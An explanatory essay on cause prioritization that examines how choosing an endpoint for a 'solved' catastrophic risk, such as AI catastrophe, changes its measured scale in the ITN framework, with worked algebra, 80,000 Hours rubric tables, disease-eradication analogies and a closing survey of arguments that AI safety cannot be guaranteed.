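# What it means to solve a catastrophic risk completely, and how the answer changes the measured scale of the problem

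## How scale is measured, and why a probability needs an endpoint

Cause prioritization means comparing problems, such as malaria, factory farming or climate change, to find where an extra dollar or year of work would do the most good. People usually start with scale (also called importance), which is the good that solving a problem completely would do. The scale of a disease takes a lot of work to measure, but the idea is clear. If the problem is a catastrophe that may never happen, such as one that advanced AI might cause, the idea is incomplete until somebody says what the risk would look like once solved.

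Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%. Ana says the problem is solved when the chance is zero. Ben thinks every age lives with some danger, so he would call the problem solved once the chance fell to an ordinary level, which he puts at 1%. Carla believes a 6% chance would remain however much anyone spent, so for her the problem is solved when the other four percentage points are gone. All three agree about the risk today and how bad the catastrophe would be. But they disagree about how much better the world would be with the problem solved, because solving it removes ten percentage points of risk by Ana's definition, nine by Ben's and four by Carla's.

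### The three-factor formula

"Scale" has its technical meaning in the ITN framework, which compares causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), according to *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. In its informal form, the framework consists of three questions about a cause: how big it is, how solvable, and how neglected. These questions can rank two causes if one is ahead on all three. Effective Altruism Concepts, a glossary of the field, points out that the informal version gives no ranking when each cause is ahead on something.

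Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, and the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours adopted it. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* starts from the quantity that a donor or a job-seeker wants to know, the good done per extra dollar or extra worker, and splits it into three ratios:

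good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first ratio is scale. The second is solvability (also called tractability), which in practice means the fraction of the problem that people expect a doubling of resources to solve. The third is neglectedness, which reflects that a dollar is a larger percentage increase where less money is already being spent. Multiplying the three ratios cancels the inner terms and leaves good done per dollar.

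An invented disease shows the formula at work. Say that it costs the world a million years of healthy life each year, that $100 million a year goes to fighting it, and that twice the money would remove a tenth of the burden. Then each 1% of the problem solved is worth 10,000 healthy years, each 1% of extra money solves 0.1% of the problem, and one dollar is 0.000001% of extra money. The product is a thousandth of a healthy year per dollar, or $1,000 per healthy year. (This treats the doubling as a straight line. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, in which case the first extra dollar does about 1.4 times as well as the average one. Estimates in this field are seldom good enough for that to matter.)

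Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived nearly the same expression from a different starting point. He assumed that if people have spent a total of z on a research problem so far, one more dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where k is a constant. If having the solution a year sooner is worth B, the dollar is worth kB/z. Here B corresponds to scale, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. He had not set out to reproduce the framework, and took the match as some evidence that the framework is robust.

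The terms cancel only if "the problem" means the same thing in every ratio. 80,000 Hours allows a user to measure scale by the good done in solving 10% of a problem instead of all of it, as long as the other factors are adjusted to match. This suggests that only some differences over what "solved" means will change the final answer.

### The points rubric

The numbers in the formula can differ by a factor of more than a thousand. For example, 80,000 Hours estimates that about $300 billion a year goes to global health and under $100 million to ending factory farming. The organisation therefore scores each factor logarithmically, with two points for every tenfold difference, and adds the scores instead of multiplying the factors. Part of its rubric for scale follows.

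| Scale score | Fall in the risk of extinction | Healthy life-years saved each year | Example from 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | no figure | Eliminate the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics |
| 14 | 1% | 1 billion | Eliminate extreme poverty |
| 12 | 0.1% | 100 million | Cure cancer |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10 million | Increase aid by a third, spent on cash transfers |
| 8 | 0.001% | 1 million | Eliminate land-use restrictions in major US cities |

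A problem scores 8 for solvability if doubling the effort would solve all of it, 6 if it would solve 10%, and 4 if it would solve 1%. A problem scores 6 for neglectedness if annual spending on it is $100 million, and it loses two points for each tenfold rise in spending.

The invented disease scores 8 for scale, 6 for solvability and 6 for neglectedness, a total of 20, which 80,000 Hours converts into about 100 healthy years saved annually by each extra worker. A direct calculation gives the same figure. The 80,000 Hours neglectedness table puts $100 million and 1,000 workers in the same row, so a worker costs about $100,000, which buys 100 healthy years at $1,000 each. An extinction risk with the same solvability and neglectedness scores but a scale score of 16 totals 28, which converts to a fall in risk of 0.001 percentage points per extra worker. Doubling the effort removes a tenth of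 ten percentage points, and that one point is divided among a thousand extra workers.

80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is more effective to work on than another if its total score is at least 4 points higher, which represents a factor of 100. It considers a gap of 3 points or less a close call. Since 3 points represents a factor of about 30, the organisation thinks errors in the inputs could produce even a thirtyfold estimated advantage.

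There are other reasons to treat the scores as rough. 80,000 Hours warns on the page that the article and its yardsticks are "not fully up-to-date with our latest thinking", though it stands by the broad ideas. It also calls the exchange rates between the columns extremely uncertain, and those rates equate a 0.1% fall in extinction risk with a cure for cancer. In 2016 the scores placed risks from AI more than a thousand times above health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. The current list of problems from 80,000 Hours still has risks from AI at the top and uses the same three factors, but it shows no numbers.

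The definition of scale has come to matter more. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving reports in *Strategic Cause Selection* that over the past decade it has placed significantly more weight on importance relative to the other factors. Its question about importance is looser than 80,000 Hours's. It asks how much good "a major breakthrough" could accomplish, and counts a lower risk of global catastrophe as one such good. Readers therefore don't have to imagine the whole problem solved, but they do have to decide how large the breakthrough would be.

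### A burden that exists and a catastrophe that may not come

Cancer accounts for 8% of the world's ill-health and malaria for 2.7%, according to the 2013 data that 80,000 Hours uses, so ridding the world of cancer would do about three times as much good as ridding it of malaria. The World Malaria Report 2025 put the number of malaria cases in 2024 at 282 million (allAfrica, *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals*), and solving the problem completely would clearly mean reducing that number to zero. Partial progress can be measured against the same kind of endpoint. Measles killed an estimated 72,000 people in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2000 (Africanews, *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps*, 2026), which shows roughly how far the world has come towards zero, although countries that get there still have to keep the disease from returning.

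Research problems of the kind Cotton-Barratt had in mind also have an endpoint. His model suits a search for something like a malaria vaccine, which has either been found or not, and which might let people deal with all or much of the problem "once and for all".

A 10% chance of catastrophe cannot be measured by counting victims, and there is no moment when an observer discovers the true figure. If no catastrophe occurs, the risk could have been 10% or 1%, because that was the more likely outcome in either case. An estimate may show that the risk has fallen, but it does not define the point at which the work is complete, so whoever measures the scale of the risk has to choose that endpoint.

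People often choose an endpoint without noticing. 80,000 Hours illustrates a scale score of 16 with the example "eliminate" the risk of nuclear war and pandemics, which assumes without comment that the endpoint is zero risk. It also warns that someone with a motive could make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently. The warning is about breadth, such as "global health" versus "malaria", but the point at which a risk counts as solved is also part of the definition. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, an informal guide to back-of-the-envelope calculations ("BOTECs") with the ITN framework, advises that the method is safest for reasonably narrow problems of a similar kind "that we can picture solving", such as malaria and diabetes, and that readers should trust it less the more speculative the problem becomes.

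### Reductions in risk: how much, and over what period

A fall in risk from 10% to 9% is one percentage point in absolute terms and one tenth in relative terms. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) defines a relative reduction by a fraction f as one that takes a risk r down to (1 − f)r, and an absolute reduction by f as one that takes it down to r − f. The two reductions are similar in size when r is large, and the factor between them grows as r shrinks.

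On the rubric, "a reduction in the risk of extinction of 10%" could mean an absolute or a relative reduction. If the risk starts at 10%, an absolute reduction takes it to zero and scores 16, while a relative reduction takes it to 9%, a drop of one percentage point, and scores 14. The absolute reading fits better because 80,000 Hours gives a gain in the expected value of the future as the equivalent measure, and removing one percentage point of extinction risk adds the same expected value whether the risk started at 10% or 50%. Solvability, by contrast, is relative, because it is a share of the problem and can't be computed until the size of the whole problem is fixed.

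Any statement of risk must also specify a time span. Period risk is the chance of catastrophe in one period, usually a century. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over many periods. It equals 1 − (1 − r)^N if the period risk is r in each of N centuries. A risk of 10% per century, unchanged for ten centuries, gives a cumulative risk of about 65%.

Thorstad uses the distinction against a well-known claim by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2013 that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom assumed a future of 10^16 lives, spread over a billion years on Earth. His multiplication is correct, but the claim only makes sense if the reduction is in the cumulative risk over all ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long at a constant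 risk per century, that risk could be no higher than about two in a million. Thorstad notes that many estimates for the present century are around 15 to 20%, so Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction would require cutting the risk per century by a factor of roughly a hundred thousand.

His arithmetic assumes that the danger is the same in every century, which someone who expects AI risk to pass after a few dangerous decades would reject. Still, the example shows that a probability means little without a stated period. In the case of Ana, Ben and Carla, the 10% is a risk that humanity faces once, but recurring risks need separate treatment.

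### Starting risk, endpoint and value at stake

Write r0 for the starting risk, the probability of the catastrophe before the extra effort that someone is assessing. Write r* for the endpoint, the probability at which the problem counts as fully solved. The value at stake is the difference between how good the world would be without the catastrophe and how good it would be with it. Then

scale = (r0 − r*) × value at stake

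For a risk of extinction, the rubric's scale score is 18 + 2 × log10(r0 − r*), where r0 and r* are probabilities written as fractions. A difference of 0.1 gives a score of 16, and a difference of 0.01 gives 14.

The value at stake is usually the most disputed part. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* uses what it calls oversimplified figures, one generation per century for 100 million years, and gets a million future generations. Someone who counts only people alive today would use a far smaller value. The choice of value changes the scale of an extinction risk far more than the gap between Ana's ten points and Carla's four. But it multiplies all three answers by the same number, so it doesn't settle whose r* is right.

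Their answers correspond to three conventions:

- **Zero endpoint.** A risk is solved only when its probability is zero, so r* = 0 and the scale is the whole starting risk times the value at stake.
- **Background endpoint.** A risk is solved when it is back at a stated reference rate, which for Ben means r* = 1%.
- **Reducible endpoint.** A risk is solved when everything that effort could remove has been removed, so that r* = (1 − φ) × r0, where φ, the reducible share, is the fraction of the starting risk that effort could remove even with unlimited spending.

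Carla's φ is 0.4. The idea behind it is that an approach may be able to solve only a small part of a problem no matter how much money goes into it, which *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* discusses as "hard upper limits".

If a project reduces the risk from 10% to 9%, it solves a tenth of the problem under Ana's definition, a ninth under Ben's and a quarter under Carla's. Under Carla's definition, the problem has the smallest scale, but the project solves the largest share of it. How much the choice of endpoint matters depends on whether these two differences cancel.

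## When the choice of endpoint cancels out, and when it does not

The two differences cancel if each person uses their own endpoint for both scale and solvability. A tenth of Ana's ten percentage points, a ninth of Ben's nine and a quarter of Carla's four all come to one percentage point of risk. People who disagree about what "solved" means can therefore agree about what a project is worth. The choice of endpoint does affect the answer if they compare scale alone, or use one endpoint for scale and another for solvability.

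### The algebra

Write V for the value at stake, W for the resources that already go to the problem each year, and Δr for the fall in risk that a doubling of W would bring. The three factors are then

- scale = (r0 − r*) × V
- solvability = Δr ÷ (r0 − r*)
- neglectedness = 1 ÷ W

The gap between the starting risk and the endpoint, r0 − r*, appears on top in scale and underneath in solvability. Multiplying the factors removes it:

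scale × solvability × neglectedness = (Δr ÷ W) × V

The right-hand side is the risk removed per extra dollar times the value at stake, and r* has cancelled out. Δr doesn't depend on r* either. It is how far a doubling of effort would lower the risk, which depends on what the money would do. Ana, Ben and Carla could agree on Δr even if they disagreed about the endpoint.

The result rests on some assumptions. The endpoint has to be below the starting risk, or there is no problem to solve a share of. Each percentage point of risk removed has to be worth as much as any other, which is not always true of a risk that returns every century. And r* has to have the same value in scale as in solvability.

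The choice of what to count as current spending cancels out in a similar way. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning the work of groups that consciously aim at the problem. For ageing, this leaves out most biomedical research, which probably accounts for most of the progress. Ageing then looks more neglected than it is, but it also looks less solvable, because doubling the small direct budget solves less of the problem. 80,000 Hours thinks that a broader count, weighted by how well directed the effort is, would give roughly the same answer if the scorer used it for both neglectedness and solvability.

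### One risk scored with three endpoints

The rubric's solvability score is 8 + 2 × log10(s), where s is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Suppose doubling the effort would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from the stipulated 10% to 9.5%. To keep the numbers round, suppose also that Carla now thinks half of the risk is reducible, so φ is 0.5 instead of 0.4.

| Endpoint | r* | Risk to remove (percentage points) | Scale score | Share solved by a doubling | Solvability score | Sum |
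|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 10 | 16 | 5% | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Background | 1% | 9 | 15.9 | 5.6% | 5.5 | 21.4 |
| Reducible (φ = 0.5) | 5% | 5 | 15.4 | 10% | 6 | 21.4 |

Carla's earlier φ of 0.4 would give her 15.2 for scale and 6.2 for solvability, which again add up to 21.4.

Neglectedness adds the same number to every row, so the three totals stay equal.

80,000 Hours says a user could instead score the good done by solving 10% of a problem, if they adjust the other factors to match. The same result holds here. With the zero endpoint, solving 10% of this problem removes one percentage point of risk, which scores 14. Doubling effort would achieve half of that smaller goal, which scores 7.4, so the sum is still 21.4.

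### Measuring progress instead of a full solution

It is possible to do without an endpoint by asking what a little progress is worth. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, write X for progress on a problem and W for the work done on it. They define importance as the value of a small increase in X, and they distinguish this from the importance of solving the problem completely. The value of a little more work is then

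value per unit of work = (value per unit of X) × (units of X per unit of work)

If X counts percentage points of risk removed, each unit is worth a hundredth of V, and we don't need to choose an endpoint. If X is instead the percentage of the problem solved, which MacAskill and colleagues call the simplest way to think about X, the size of each unit depends on the endpoint. One per cent of the problem is 0.1 percentage points of risk for Ana, 0.09 for Ben and 0.05 for Carla.

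The remaining factor, progress per unit of work (dX/dW), can be split further. Cotton-Barratt's way gives the familiar pair: progress for a given percentage increase in work, times 1/W. MacAskill and colleagues find this sensible but most intuitive when returns diminish. If progress is simply proportional to work, his measure of tractability rises as more work goes in, even though the next hour achieves exactly as much as the last one did. Their alternative uses X0, the value of X that would count as a full solution, and W0, the total work that a full solution would take:

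dX/dW = (X0 ÷ W0) × [(dX/dW) ÷ (X0 ÷ W0)]

Here X0/W0 measures how easy the problem is on average. The expression in square brackets, called leverage, measures how much easier progress is now than on average. High leverage means relatively easy progress is still available, whether or not much work has already been done.

Suppose that the next $100 million would remove half a percentage point of risk, and that removing all five reducible percentage points would cost $10 billion. The average is then 0.05 percentage points per $100 million, so leverage is 10. Somebody else might count the problem as solved after removing four percentage points, at a total cost of $4 billion. The average would then be 0.1 percentage points per $100 million, and leverage would be 5. With either endpoint, multiplying the average by the leverage gives half a percentage point for the next $100 million.

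The split breaks down if Ana uses it, though. By Carla's estimate, no amount of work would bring the risk to zero, so W0 is infinite, the average is zero and leverage is infinite. Their product is undefined, even though the next $100 million would still remove half a percentage point. MacAskill and colleagues also allow W0 to be the work needed "to achieve some relevant benchmark", and a risk with an irreducible part needs such a benchmark. Carla might need one too, if extra spending brings the risk ever closer to her limit without reaching it.

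### Scale on its own, and mismatched endpoints

None of this helps someone who ranks problems by scale alone. With φ = 0.5, the choice of endpoint makes little difference, since the zero and reducible endpoints give scale scores only 0.6 apart, and 80,000 Hours would treat even a gap of 3 in the total score as a close call. But if only a hundredth of the risk is reducible, the scores are 16 and 12. On the rubric, the same four-point gap separates curing cancer from eliminating the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics.

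*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) observes that researchers overweight neglectedness, which is often the easiest factor to estimate, and advises them to choose problems at the margin by the product of scale, neglectedness and solvability. Researchers can overweight scale in the same way when the catastrophe is large and its solvability is very uncertain.

Published statements of scale also use different endpoints. 80,000 Hours' *Global priorities research*, a profile of research into which problems matter most, measures scale by what the work might achieve. It suggests that better prioritisation by governments and other institutions could plausibly lower extinction risk by between 1% and 10%, which would score between 14 and 16 if those are percentage points. That range isn't directly comparable with the 16 for eliminating nuclear war and pandemics, because it measures what one line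 of work might achieve, rather than the effect of eliminating two risks entirely.

A mismatch inside the calculation is harder to notice. Imagine that a generalist estimates scale by picturing a world with no danger from AI at all, and then asks specialists how much of the problem a doubling of their field would solve. The specialists naturally think of the part that their field can do something about. Scale is then r0 × V, while solvability is Δr ÷ (φ × r0), and the product comes to

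(1 ÷ φ) × (Δr ÷ W) × V

This is too large by a factor of 1/φ. The next table is based on a starting risk of 10% and the assumption that doubling effort always removes a tenth of the reducible part.

| φ | Risk removed by a doubling (percentage points) | Scale plus solvability, one endpoint | Scale to zero, solvability on the reducible part | Overstatement in rubric points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 21.4 | 22 | 0.6 |
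| 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 18 | 22 | 4 |

The mismatched total is 22 in every row because φ is no longer in the calculation. A problem that effort can greatly affect therefore gets the same score as one it can barely affect. In the last row, the error alone is 4 points, enough to reach 80,000 Hours' threshold for reasonable confidence.

The opposite mismatch, measuring scale by the reducible part of the risk but solvability against zero, understates the product by the same factor. Mixing the zero and background endpoints makes little difference in this example, because ten percentage points and nine differ by less than 0.1 on the rubric.

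80,000 Hours first defines solvability as the fraction of "the problem" that a doubling would solve, and later as the fraction of "the remaining problem", which could lead to another mistake. Suppose a disease's yearly death toll has already fallen by nine tenths. Someone who measured scale by the original toll and solvability by the remaining deaths would overstate the product tenfold. The same mistake can happen with a risk if the scale figure is out of date. If earlier work had cut the risk from 20% to 10%, using the old figure for scale and the new one for solvability would double the result. The heading of 80,000 Hours' solvability table removes the ambiguity by specifying the problem as "defined in Scale".

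### Default solvability, and whether a hundredfold range is enough

According to 80,000 Hours, solvability is typically the hardest factor to score because it requires anticipating the future. If an evaluator gives every problem a standard solvability value, such as 10% per doubling (a score of 6), nothing offsets a change in scale. The 10% risk then scores 22 with the zero endpoint and 21.9 with the background endpoint. With the reducible endpoint, it scores 21.4 at φ = 0.5 and 18 at φ = 0.01.

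In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Thomas Kwa (2022) makes a serious argument that a standard value is not far wrong. He considers someone who concedes that one cause is 300 times larger than another, but replies that it might also be 100 times less tractable. Kwa thinks this is a much stronger claim than it seems. He assumes logarithmic returns, so that each doubling of resources solves a similar share of a problem, and takes 10% per doubling as his baseline.

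Each doubling of resources would solve 1% of a problem ten times less tractable than the baseline. Solving an expected 10% of it would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. Kwa believes that most problems people can solve in principle are easier than that. He expects that with a thousand times the resources, humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture in mathematics. One doubling would more or less finish a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but opportunities that good are rare among large and neglected problems. That leaves a range from 1% to 100% per doubling, a factor of 100.

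Kwa's exceptions include problems where returns are far from logarithmic, such as clearing a heap of rubbish from a backyard, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount removed. They also include problems that are impossible to solve even in theory and problems with no plan of attack. He gives the lack of a plan as a further reason why nobody researches teleportation.

A risk that effort can only partly remove is neither solvable nor hopeless, so it doesn't fit neatly among the exceptions. Whether the argument covers it depends on φ and on the endpoint. Suppose that solving the problem means reducing the risk to zero. If φ is 0.5, a thousand times the resources could still remove far more than 10% of the risk, and the argument holds. If φ is below 0.1, no amount of money could remove 10%, so the step about ten doublings fails. With φ = 0.01, ten doublings could remove at most 1%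 of the risk, an average of 0.1% each. That average is a hundred times below Kwa's baseline and ten times below the bottom of his range. Even if a single doubling removed the whole 1%, it would only reach the bottom of that range.

The reducible endpoint counts only the risk that effort can remove, so a range of 1% to 100% per doubling is as reasonable here as it is for other solvable problems. A default of 10% therefore belongs with a scale that covers only the reducible part. Combining it with a scale measured down to zero gives the totals of 22 in the mismatch table.

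Uncertainty about φ preserves part of the argument for the zero endpoint. Solvability is an expected share, so even a small chance that the whole risk is reducible raises it considerably. Someone who gives that a one-in-five chance, and would expect the baseline 10% per doubling in that case, has an expected solvability of at least 2%, which is within Kwa's range. Someone whose estimate is well below 1% has to be rather confident that φ is small.

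Participants in the discussion under Kwa's post considered how easily anyone can be that confident. Their example was a high-school student who has already spent 100 hours on a problem of unknown difficulty without success. One participant thought the student would probably have more than a 1% chance of solving it in another 100 hours, however hard it looked, because the student might find some trick. Another thought that less than 1% was reasonable if the student had run out of tools and could not learn new ones.

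A comment on Kwa's post describes logarithmic returns as essentially an ignorance prior, an assumption for people who know little about a problem's structure. The commenter points out that, for a COVID vaccine, everyone could see that increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would not appreciably raise the chance of success, whereas increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would. Good evidence that most of a risk is irreducible would also be knowledge of the problem's structure, and so a reason to drop the logarithmic assumption.

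Another comment goes further, with the example of a researcher who will solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, after 20 years of work. "Solve alignment" and "solve the part that will be finished by tomorrow" involve the same work today and the same resources, so they offer the same good per dollar. Their importance differs enormously, so their tractability must differ just as much in the other direction. Kwa replies that knowing the problem takes 20 years is strong evidence against the logarithmic assumption. That fairly defends his range for problems of unknown difficulty, but the example still shows that redrawing a problem's boundary also changes its tractability.

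The way people define problems may hide this. Another commenter on Kwa's post suggests that they tend to draw the boundaries so that most of the work still lies ahead. Fewer than 10% of the world's people are undernourished, yet we don't naturally think of global undernourishment as more than 90% solved. If the commenter is right, problems seem similarly solvable partly because people have adjusted how broadly they define them. The commenter adds that this adjustment doesn't change the good done per dollar, which is the cancellation result again, but advises against reading too much into comparisons of tractability between causes.

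### Whether the formula needs an answer before it can give one

John Halstead, who has worked on cause prioritization at the charity Founders Pledge, objects to the formula itself. The product of the three factors is the good done per extra dollar, so anyone who can fill them in can already work out what another million dollars would achieve. He questions why they would calculate three separate terms when the framework is meant for cases where cost-effectiveness is unknown.

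The algebra above gives his objection some support, because solvability can't be computed without Δr, and Δr, W and V together determine the answer. The scorer divides by r0 − r* in one place and multiplies by it in another, so the term cancels.

One reply to Halstead's argument is that people find the separate factors easier to estimate than the whole. A critic said he would struggle to estimate how much good another $1,000 of technical AI safety research would do, or what share of the problem another $100 would solve. He felt somewhat more confident estimating how good it would be to solve technical AI safety, how much of it a doubling of money or researchers would solve, and how much the world spends on it now. Someone else doubted that this was any easier, since both methods require some idea of what it would cost to "solve" AI safety.

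*Factoring cost-effectiveness* makes a more general case for separating how good a cause is from how good an intervention is relative to its cause, so that researchers can use suitable tools for each. 80,000 Hours agrees that direct comparison is sensible where data on past interventions exist and the outcomes are of one kind, such as years of healthy life. It adopted the three factors because such data are very hard to get for political advocacy, original research, and fields where nobody yet knows of an intervention that works.

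These replies are a reasonable defence of the method as a way of thinking. But a question about a catastrophe, such as "how good would it be to solve technical AI safety?", has no definite answer until someone specifies an endpoint. If the estimator pictures one endpoint when answering that question and another when thinking about a doubling, the easier questions produce a worse estimate than the hard one would have.

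Halstead prefers a direct estimate wherever one is feasible. One of his examples is Jason Matheny's calculation that a $20 billion system to detect and deflect asteroids would produce benefits equivalent to saving a life for every $2.50 spent. That calculation doesn't require deciding how much asteroid risk would remain in a fully solved world. Similarly, if an extra $100 million would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.5%, the cost is $200 million per percentage point. Ana, Ben and Carla can compare that cost with other ways of lowering the same risk without agreeing on what "solved" means.

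Where a direct estimate isn't feasible, Halstead proposes using the three factors differently. An assessor first ranks problems by the ratio of their importance to the resources they already receive, then considers whether other obstacles, such as political opposition or the need for coordination, are serious enough to change the order. Halstead accepts that the ranking is coarse and can't be produced by adding up scores. This procedure is more sensitive to the choice of endpoint than 80,000 Hours' formula is. With φ = 0.01, the initial ratio for a risk is a hundred times higher under the zero endpoint than under the reducible one, and only the assessor's judgement about tractability can correct for the difference.

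## Solving as bringing the probability to zero

Ana's zero endpoint gives a risk its largest possible scale, r0 × V, so the stipulated 10% chance of an AI catastrophe counts in full and scores 16. The top row of the 80,000 Hours rubric, "Eliminate the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics", also uses a zero endpoint. Its score of 16 implies that the two risks together make up about ten percentage points of extinction risk, or an equivalent loss of future value. The example for a score of 4, "Identify all risky asteroids", need not bring the risk to zero, because astronomers could identify every risky asteroid without deflecting any.

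### The case for measuring to zero

A scorer who measures scale as the benefit of bringing the probability to zero needs to know only r0 and the value at stake, not how much of the problem anyone could solve. 80,000 Hours treats ageing this way. It calls the problem huge in scale because almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, and adds that many scientists think ageing is very hard to prevent. Those doubts lower the problem's solvability but don't change its scale.

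Opinions about feasibility can also change much faster than the size of a problem. Dowdle reports in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* that an international task force reviewed more than 80 infectious diseases in 1993 and concluded that six were eradicable. He warns that a "not eradicable" verdict can change completely if research produces a better tool. If scale depended on such verdicts, a new vaccine could suddenly make a disease look like a bigger problem, even though no more people had fallen ill.

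Defining a solution as zero probability also applies the same standard to every problem. If one advocate measures the scale of nuclear war by the benefit of reducing its probability to zero, and another measures pandemics by the benefit of reducing their probability to a level she considers tolerable, part of the difference between their scores comes from the different endpoints they chose.

The figure is also an upper bound, because a probability can't fall below zero. No project can gain more than r0 × V by reducing this risk, whatever its budget. The bound helps evaluators set small risks aside. Suppose another catastrophe would be as bad as the AI one but has a probability of 0.01%. Removing that risk entirely would score 10, whereas cutting the AI risk from 10% to 9% would score 14. Unless the smaller risk is at least a hundred times cheaper to remove, an evaluator can prefer the AI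 project without asking how much of the smaller risk is reducible. The bound doesn't cover side benefits for other problems, and it may be far above what effort will achieve.

### What zero requires for a disease

Public-health specialists have tried to bring diseases to zero for more than a century, and for much of that time they disagreed about what "eradication" meant. Some used the word for the extinction of a germ, others for the absence of a disease even without preventive measures, and others for an end to transmission within one area. Participants in a March 1997 workshop distinguished five levels, which Dowdle defines as follows.

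| Level | What it requires | Where | Do measures have to continue? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Disease at an acceptable level | Locally | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of disease | No new cases of the disease | A defined area | Yes | Neonatal tetanus |
| Elimination of infections | No new infections | A defined area | Yes | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | No new infections, permanently | Worldwide | No | Smallpox |
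| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in laboratories | Everywhere | Not specified | None |

In this list, "elimination" lasts only as long as people keep up the work. A later proposal published by the CDC, the US public-health agency, would have replaced the word with "regional eradication". If the risk from AI stayed near zero only while inspectors and monitoring systems kept working, the achievement would resemble the elimination of measles more than the eradication of smallpox, and its cost would continue.

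Smallpox hasn't reached the last row. The World Health Organization (WHO) authorises two laboratories to hold the virus, in Atlanta and in Koltsovo, Russia. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, reaffirmed in 2011 that the stocks should eventually be destroyed. But in 2024 it endorsed keeping them for research, with another review due by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. WHO inspectors visited the Atlanta laboratory in April and May 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction.

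An outbreak could also come from outside the official stocks. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that 16 old vials were found in another American facility in 2014, and that six of them contained viable virus. Destroying every vial wouldn't remove the danger, because scientists could now recreate the virus with public information and common laboratory methods. In 2015 an advisory group concluded that the risk of smallpox re-emerging had increased. The world still keeps an estimated 600 to 700 million doses of vaccine.

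Smallpox, public health's one example of eradication, no longer causes any cases, but the probability of another outbreak is not zero. Solving AI risk in the strict sense means bringing the probability of a catastrophe to zero, which is a higher standard than smallpox eradication met.

### Zero and nearly zero

A more general objection to the convention is that a reasonable person never assigns probability zero to an open empirical question. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, a probability that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. Someone who gave an AI catastrophe no chance would therefore have to ignore every warning sign. If the probability should never be zero, it seems nobody could ever call the problem solved.

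Ana uses zero as the point to measure from, so she doesn't have to believe that the probability will ever reach it. Physicists similarly measure temperature from absolute zero, although no laboratory can cool anything that far.

For a risk that humanity faces once, the last fraction of a percentage point hardly matters anyway. If 0.1 of the ten percentage points remained, the scale score would be 15.991 instead of 16, a change of less than 0.01. In general, leaving a fraction ε of the starting risk changes the score by 2 × log10(1 − ε). To lose a whole point, about 68% of the risk would have to remain. Ana can therefore read "zero" as "low enough that the remainder doesn't affect the comparison". (This doesn't hold for a risk that returns every century, where zero for ever can be worth vastly more than nearly zero.)

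### Whether anyone can guarantee that AI is safe

Some researchers object that advanced AI can't be made safe with certainty, so the zero endpoint can't be reached. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people can hope for safer AI but never for 100% safe AI. He concentrates on the hardest case, a system that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. He accepts that people can fully verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. In an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compares the goal to a "perpetual safety machine" that must never make a mistake, however advanced the AI becomes and whoever attacks it.

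*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his case into premises. One is that nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Another is that a self-modifying system can store parts of its code elsewhere, which undermines any guarantee about the code people have inspected. An existential catastrophe would also leave no chance to correct a mistake.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a mathematical version of the argument by applying Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs can determine about other programs. The theorem implies that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour is safe on every possible input.

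Some safe programs will have no proof of safety, but it may still be possible to prove that others are safe. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can decide which statements are provable, yet people still prove individual theorems. Even then, a proof guarantees that the deployed system is safe only under four conditions, including that the verifier is sound and that the formal definition of safety captures what people mean by the word.

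Accepting a small chance of failure may not make verification easy. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that checking whether a system is safe remains coNP-complete even with some tolerance for error. No known method for such problems stays practical in every case as the system grows. But results like this concern the worst case. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, relies on several of them and still accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives may be achievable under restricted conditions. He rules out a general guarantee for systems used in open-ended situations. He sees AI safety as never-ending work, which in public-health terms is closer to control than to eradication.

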